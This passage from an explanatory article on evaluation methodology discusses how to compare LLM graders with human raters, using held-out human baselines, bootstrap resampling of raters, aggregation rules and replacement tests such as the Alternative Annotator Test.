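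So far, disagreement between raters has counted as error, but raters may also want different things. Suppose three editors from a local station give an article about a town council a 5, and three from a national station give it a 0. The mean is 2.5, which matches nobody's opinion. Adding more editors from both stations would make the mean more precise, but it still wouldn't show how well the article suits either audience.

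Raters can disagree even when their average rating is highly reliable. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that a test made of randomly drawn questions becomes almost perfectly reliable as it gets longer, even if the questions measure several different abilities. By the same reasoning, a large panel gives a reliable estimate of the average opinion, however much its members' tastes differ.

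Such differences may be common. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) cites research that attributes most disagreement on individual items to differences in perspective or to ambiguous items, not to noise. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of the search query "gps", where the user might want to buy a device or read about the technology.

If the raters fall into recognisable groups, a researcher can calculate a separate consensus for each group and test the grader against each. The researcher can also build disagreement into the gains. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) sets an item's gain to the probability that a random user would find it relevant, given the label that an assessor chose. NDCG then gives a higher score to a grader that ranks items well for the average user, and a label that other people often dispute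 adds less to the score.

Bias shared by all the raters is harder to detect. Suppose all five editors tend to overrate long articles, and f is long, so they give it 0.5 points too much. With no other errors, f's mean is 3.2 and the panel's top five is a, b, f, c, d. A grader with the same bias toward long articles produces the same list and scores a perfect 1 on both measures. The grader that ranks the articles in their true order scores 0.8 for overlap and 0.98 for NDCG@5.

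Adding more editors with the same habit would not remove the extra 0.5. The reliability calculation would treat it as part of f's true value, because it defines the true value as the average score similar raters would give. The correlation ceiling likewise limits agreement with these raters' average opinion, even if that opinion is wrong.

In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between random errors, which change when people repeat the labelling, and systematic errors, which stay the same. Inter-rater agreement statistics are not designed to detect systematic errors. Elangovan and colleagues argue that machines' errors tend to be systematic. A grader's score falls if its systematic errors differ from the raters' and rises if they coincide.

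*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that two reliable panels can still disagree. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items. Each panel's average scores were highly reliable, but the two panels agreed less with each other. Random error can't explain much of that gap, because averaging had already removed most of the error. But the agreement measure also falls when one panel gives higher scores overall, so the gap doesn't prove that people and models would rank the items differently.

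A researcher needs evidence from outside the panel to look for shared bias. An expert could recheck a sample of items, or raters could score two versions of the same article that differ only in length. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people would only reproduce the bias.

### Mean, median or majority vote

The best way to combine ratings depends on the kind of error the researcher expects. If errors follow a bell curve, the mean is the most precise choice, and the median of five ratings is only about as precise as the mean of three or four.

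The median is safer than the mean when a rater may have misread the scale or clicked the wrong button. If the editors rate article a at 5, 5, 5, 4 and 0, the mean is 3.8 and the median is 5. If the 0 was a slip, the median is closer to the truth. But the editor who gave the 0 may have noticed that the story was false, and the median would not reflect that.

Majority vote suits categories, such as whether a document answers a question, but it discards much of the information in graded ratings. If the editors must use whole numbers, the most likely rating for each of articles c, d, e and f is 3. With enough editors, all four would get a consensus of 3, and a tie-break would decide which three join a and b in the top five. Adding editors helps the mean separate these articles but makes the majority vote more likely to tie. The median has the same problem with whole-number ratings.

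The rule for settling tied votes also affects the consensus. In *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024), five people rated each of 3,500 written explanations, and ties went to the better label. This rule produces higher consensus labels than settling ties in favour of the lower label, so it can make a generous grader look more accurate.

Brassard and colleagues also measured how much the majority labels depended on individual raters. The rank correlation with the votes of all five raters was 0.91 for the votes of four and 0.89 for the votes of three. These figures overstate how well a new panel would agree, because everyone in the smaller groups was also in the full group.

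Recalculating the results under several rules is an easy check. When Huang and Zhou did this, Elo's kappa at a cutoff of 6 ranged from 0.267 to 0.318, while direct rating's ranged from 0.034 to 0.050. The difference between the methods therefore doesn't depend on the rule. But all the rules use the same reviewers' ratings, so this check doesn't test whether different reviewers would have changed the result.

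### Resampling the raters

To estimate how much the choice of raters matters, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random resamples of the data. For five editors who each rated all ten articles, it works as follows:

1. Draw five editors at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and keep all of each editor's ratings together.
2. Combine their ratings into a new consensus.
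3. Recalculate the grader's NDCG@5 and top-five overlap, including a new ideal DCG and a new human top five.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each editor's ratings need to stay together because editors have consistent tastes. An editor who likes long articles, for example, will favour all of them. If the researcher drew a new set of editors for each article, these tastes would partly cancel out and the interval would be too narrow.

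Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the difference. They used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and simulated a comparison between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, and 0.045 when they kept each rater's ratings together. (The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.)

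The effect was larger in a collection of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues ignored the batches, 500 ratings were enough to detect a significant difference in accuracy. When they resampled whole batches and then the raters and comments within them, they needed 2,500.

The researcher usually needs to resample the articles as well, because a different set of articles would also give a different result. For a rank correlation, the researcher can draw articles with replacement, as with editors. But for top-five overlap, an article drawn twice could take two of the five places. If the study covers many days of news, it is better to resample whole days. If it has only one list, the researcher can resample just the editors and state that the interval applies only to those articles.

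Huang and Zhou compute their intervals by resampling papers but not reviewers. This is less serious than it would be if five editors rated every paper, because resampling papers also changes which reviewers are included. The intervals still don't account for the habits of reviewers who handled several papers or, as Huang and Zhou point out, for the variation from running the model again.

A researcher comparing two graders should calculate the difference between their scores within each resample instead of checking whether their separate intervals overlap. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) rescored 24 search systems using 1,000 random combinations of assessors, on measures that included NDCG@100 and precision at 10. When a combination raised one system's score, it tended to raise the others' too. Subtracting one score from another removes much of this shared movement, so the difference between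 two graders can be more certain than either score.

The bootstrap is rough with only five editors. An average resample contains only 3.4 different editors, and the method understates the error variance of the mean by about a fifth. Each resample also adds new error to the error already in the ratings, so a grader that closely matches the original consensus will tend to score lower on the resamples. The interval still reflects the uncertainty better than one that treats the five editors' average as exact, but recruiting more editors would improve both the consensus and the estimate of its error.

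## Setting the grader beside a single human rater

A grader's agreement with the human average is easier to interpret beside a figure for how well a single person would do. Researchers often correlate the grader with the average of a whole panel, then wrongly compare the result with the average correlation between two raters. This favors the grader because averaging removes much of the individual error from the panel's ratings, while each human rater is compared with one other person, whose ratings still contain that error. An extra human rater who was no better than the others would also seem to outperform them if compared with the panel average.

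The held-out human baseline avoids this problem. The researcher sets one rater aside, measures that rater's agreement with the average of the others, and repeats this for every rater. This compares the grader and the held-out rater against nearly the same target.

### From pairs of raters to a held-out rater

If a study reports only r, the average correlation between two raters, readers can estimate the held-out baseline from it. The estimate assumes that each rater's scores have a variance of 1 and that every pair of raters has a correlation of r, with n raters remaining after one is set aside.

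- The covariance between the held-out rater's scores and the sum of the others' scores is n × r.
- The variance of that sum is n + n(n − 1)r, because it contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of r.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation of the sum. (The held-out rater's standard deviation is 1, and using the mean instead of the sum changes nothing.)

After simplifying, this gives

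correlation of one rater with the mean of n others = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1)r)

The table shows how much the number of other raters matters.

| Correlation between two raters | 2 others | 4 others | 15 others | Unlimited others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

In the conference data, the single-reviewer reliability r is 0.327 and there are an average of 3.05 other reviewers per paper, so the formula predicts a correlation of 0.442 between one reviewer and the mean of the others. Huang and Zhou measured this correlation directly and found 0.445.

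That is more than twice the 0.204 that GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings reached on the full set of papers. The true gap is slightly larger because the model's target included every reviewer. The formula gives a single reviewer 0.47 against an average of 4.05 other reviewers. For accept-or-reject decisions, kappa is 0.341 for a reviewer and 0.112 for the model at its matched cutoff.

The average should exclude the held-out rater, because including their scores inflates their correlation with it. With 16 raters and an r of 0.158, one rater's expected correlation is 0.34 with the mean of the other 15 and 0.46 with the mean of all 16. The single experts in *NormasTCU* had this advantage, since their labels were part of the combined labels.

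### Sixteen managers and one model

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, studied whether clarifying a business problem improves a model's advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the decisions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them. To check the grader, 16 practising managers rated ten of the decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how well the decision respected the stated constraints. This gave 40 scores per rater.

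The Spearman correlation between pairs of managers averaged only 0.158 and ranged from −0.24 to 0.88. The grader's correlation with the managers' mean was 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues used 0.158 as their human benchmark and concluded that the grader greatly exceeded it.

The formula, which is only approximate for rank correlations, gives a correlation of about 0.34 between one manager and the mean of the other 15. The grader's lead therefore shrinks from 0.56 to 0.37. Working backwards from the grader's 0.715 gives a correlation of about 0.33 with a single manager, roughly twice the managers' correlation with each other.

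The grader agreed with this panel as closely as the average of about 11 other managers would. That is a strong but uncertain result for one model. If the 40 scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's correlation would run from about 0.52 to 0.84, still above 0.34. But the scores come from only ten decisions, so they are not independent and the real interval is probably wider. The human baseline is also uncertain.

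The managers also gave high scores to nearly everything, averaging 4.58 out of 5. Their ratings therefore varied little, which lowers the figure for human agreement. The pooled correlation also doesn't show the differences between criteria. The correlation was 0.92 for the quality of the justification but only 0.53, and not statistically significant, for whether the advice was practical.

The grader was also about a point stricter than the managers, with an average score of 3.53. Its scores were within one point of the managers' mean 57.5% of the time. So it could help to rank decisions, but someone applying a minimum score would need to recalibrate it.

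### Agreement with a majority vote

Majority votes create the same problem. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026), three people and OpenAI's o3 judged whether captions retrieved by search models matched an image. The lists contained 4,000 entries, each labelled correct or incorrect.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| o3 with the majority of the three people | 0.65 |
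| o3 with each person | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Each person with another | 0.64 to 0.68 |

The middle row shows that o3 agrees with people slightly less well than they agree with each other. The top and bottom rows don't show this gap. Beňová and colleagues describe o3 as close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one.

With three raters, comparing individual raters is simpler than holding one out, because the remaining two may disagree and leave no majority. The formula above doesn't apply to kappa, so a researcher needs the individual labels.

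### When graders seem to beat people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested several apparent cases of graders outperforming people. It reanalysed three sets of software-engineering ratings, using the model that the original researchers had found best for each.

| Items | Human ratings | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1,163 summaries of Java or Python code | Three people per summary, on adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency | GPT-4-turbo |
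| 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes | Six people, on how well the message says what changed and why | GPT-4 |
| 124 pieces of Java code | Nine students, on readability | Mistral Large |

The researchers who collected the commit-message ratings compared GPT-4's correlation with the mean of six people's ratings to the correlations between pairs of people. The two were similar, and they concluded that the model performed about as well as a human evaluator.

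He and colleagues instead compared each held-out person with the median of the others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where chance agreement is again 0. The next table gives some of their results across all items.

| Ratings | People with each other | Held-out person with the others' median | Grader with the panel's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
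| Python summaries, adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the grader appears to beat people when the baseline is their agreement with each other, but it falls below the held-out baseline. Switching to the held-out baseline raises the human score most for readability, where nine people rated each item and averaging removed the most error. The grader's deficits in those two rows are not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that its apparent lead was an artifact of the first baseline.

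Alpha also falls when a grader consistently scores too high or too low, so these results don't show that the graders would rank the items less accurately than a person would.

He and colleagues also ran three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and two systems that combine several ratings from GPT-5.4-mini. Each of the five matched the human median more closely than the original grader in at most four of nine comparisons. The newer models scored 0.60 to 0.64 on why a commit was made, below GPT-4's 0.75. Their prompts were written for the older models, which may have lowered their scores. The two combined systems did better on readability, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against a human baseline of 0.40.

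### Selecting the items that people dispute

Graders often look best on items on which the raters disagree. He and colleagues grouped the items by how closely people agreed. For the commit messages, the most disputed group contained those whose ratings differed by at least two points. On the question of why the code changed, half of the messages were in this group.

On those 200 messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the people. The table shows GPT-4's lead in fairer comparisons. A negative number means that people did better.

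| Comparison on the disputed messages | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|
| People's agreement with each other | 0.24 |
| Held-out person against the median of the other five | 0.06 |
| One group of three raters selects the messages, and the other three provide the baseline and the target | 0.03 |
| Five raters select the messages and provide the target for both GPT-4 and the sixth | −0.04 |

Neither the 0.06 nor the −0.04 is statistically significant. When the researchers compared GPT-4 and the people with individual raters instead of a median, GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07. But this comparison is still biased in GPT-4's favour, because the human figure came from the same raters whose disagreement was used to select the messages.

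Suppose an article deserves a 3 and every editor is equally likely to give it a 2, 3 or 4. A researcher selects it as a disputed article because three editors gave it a 2, a 3 and a 4. These editors differ from the median of the other two by an average of 1 point. A fourth, equally accurate editor would differ from the panel's median of 3 by an average of only 0.67 points. The fourth editor looks better because the researcher did not select the article for that editor's disagreement, and a grader has the same advantage.

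The split panel in the third row of the table removes this advantage by using different people to select and to score. He and colleagues averaged the result over all 20 ways to choose the selecting group. The method needs at least six raters, so it was not available for the code summaries.

For the summaries, they ran a human-only control with a person in the grader's place. They held out one rater, called a summary disputed if the other two disagreed, and compared the held-out rater's agreement with that of the other two. Any lead in this test can't come from a model's better judgment.

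On disputed ratings of content adequacy, GPT-4-turbo had led the held-out baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python. In the control, an ordinary human rater took the grader's place and led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python, so the human's apparent advantage was larger than the model's.

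Selection can also favor the human rater. If researchers select only items that every person scored the same, human agreement is perfect by definition and no grader can exceed it. When He and colleagues excluded the held-out rater's scores from the selection, human agreement on these "unanimous" commit messages fell from 1 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. On the readability items with the most agreement, Mistral Large's deficit fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

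Splitting items by agreement is still useful for deciding where people should keep reviewing. But a claim that a grader beats people on disputed items needs one of these controls. Comparisons over all items don't have this problem, because they don't use the ratings to select items.

### Applying the baseline to NDCG and top-five overlap

No equally simple formula exists for NDCG, but the procedure is easy to carry out with the individual ratings. For five editors who all rated the same articles, it works as follows:

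1. Set one editor aside and average the other four editors' scores.
2. Use this average to set the gains, the ideal DCG and the human top five.
3. Rank the articles by the held-out editor's scores, and calculate NDCG@5 and top-five overlap. Average over tied orders, since one person's whole-number ratings will tie often.
4. Score the grader's ranking against the same four-editor average.
5. Repeat with each editor held out, then average the human results and the grader's results separately.

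For one round of this procedure with the ten news articles, suppose the human means given earlier come from four editors, and a fifth editor rates articles a to j at 4, 5, 3, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 0 and 0. The fifth editor's top five are b, then a and f tied, then c and e tied.

| Ranking | Top-five overlap | NDCG@5, raw gains | NDCG rescaled: chance = 0, held-out editor = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out editor | 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
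| Grader A | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.72 |
| Grader B | 0.8 | 0.997 | 1.07 |
| Grader C | 0.8 | 0.688 | 0.19 |

Grader A has higher overlap than the editor but lower NDCG. Grader B matches the editor on overlap and has slightly higher NDCG. Grader C also matches the editor on overlap, even though it ranks a nearly worthless article first, so matching a person on one measure doesn't show that a grader ranks as well as a person.

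The last column is each score minus the chance level of 0.62, divided by the held-out editor's score minus 0.62. He and colleagues use a similar scale for a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which random scoring gets 0 and typical agreement between people gets 1. They compare the grader with individual ratings and give less weight to items people disagree on. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.75 on what a commit changed and 0.87 on why.

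This scale becomes unstable when people barely beat chance. On code readability, the gap between random and human scores was small, and several graders scored around 1 with wide confidence intervals. A score above 1 means the grader is closer to the other raters than a typical rater is, not that its judgments are more accurate.

If a study publishes only correlations, a reader can estimate top-k overlap with the bell-curve assumption used earlier for grant applications. For the top tenth of the ICLR papers, the expected overlap with the reviewers' average is roughly as follows.

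| Ranking | Expected overlap in the top tenth |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.17 |
| One more reviewer | 0.30 |
| Perfect grader | 0.58 |

Another reviewer would achieve an overlap of about 0.30, though that figure would look poor on its own. GPT-4o-mini's overlap is about a third of the way from chance to that level.

The grader being compared should be the version that people will use. If a funder plans to average ten runs of a model, it makes sense to compare that average with one human rater, because those are the funder's options. But the result would not show that a single run is as reliable as a person.

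### A test for replacing a rater

A held-out baseline gives one score for the grader and one for a human rater, but a researcher still has to decide whether the grader's score is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal rule for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It requires at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The test holds out each annotator in turn. For every item, it checks whether the grader or the held-out person is closer to the remaining annotators. It then calculates the share of items on which the grader is closer and the same share for the person, counting ties for both.

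The grader "wins" against an annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after correcting for multiple tests.

Suppose a grader and an editor are equally close on 60 of 100 articles, the grader is closer on 18, and the editor is closer on 22. The grader's share is 0.78 and the editor's is 0.82. With ε at 0.2, the grader passes even though it is slightly worse than the editor, because its share only has to be significantly above 0.62 (p is about 0.007 before the correction). With ε at 0.1, its share has to be significantly above 0.72, and it fails (p is about 0.17).

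Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. The choice of ε had a large effect, so a researcher should choose it before seeing the results. In the first version of the paper, which examined four models, the models failed on nearly every dataset when ε was below 0.05 and passed on nearly every one when it was above 0.3.

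The test also requires the same annotators to rate all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws at least three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much the panel's alpha falls. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items.

By default, the grader passes if the test rules out, at the 5% significance level, a rise of 10% or more in disagreement (1 minus alpha). For example, if the human raters' alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must be reliably above 0.56.

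Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95, though choosing the best result afterward can turn some near misses into passes.

They recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared opinion for a grader to preserve. The 16 managers would probably fall short, given their average correlation of 0.158. The code readability ratings, at 0.23, are just above that threshold.

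### What passing would justify

Passing either test supports using the grader instead of recruiting another rater of the same kind, for the same task and similar items, if the researcher accepts the chosen loss. It doesn't justify replacing the whole panel's average with the grader's score, because the average of five raters is more reliable than any one of them, or than a grader that only matches one of them.

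Passing also doesn't show that the grader's judgments are better than a person's. Calderon and colleagues prove that a grader predicting the annotators' mean rating would get a perfect share in their test when closeness is measured by squared error. For categories, a grader predicting the majority vote would do the same. Either grader would reproduce any bias that the annotators share. A grader can also pass against a mixed pool of raters while agreeing poorly with a minority of them, so Omar and colleagues suggest running their test separately for each group.

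Passing also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. In one dataset of machine-written summaries, people gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency. Mistral-v3, a small open model, passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores on the whole dataset. A grader that gave every summary a 5 would be as close to the annotators as a person on most items, but all its scores would tie, so its expected NDCG would be at chance level. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare ratings more weight.

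A broadcaster that wants a yes-or-no answer about rankings could adapt the test to compare days instead of individual items. For each day's articles, it would calculate NDCG@5 or top-five overlap for the grader and for a held-out editor, both against the average of the other editors' ratings. It would then compare the share of days on which the grader scores at least as high as the editor with the share on which the editor scores at least as high as the grader, using an allowance set in advance. This requires many more ratings than a test on 100 articles, because each day's list is only one observation.
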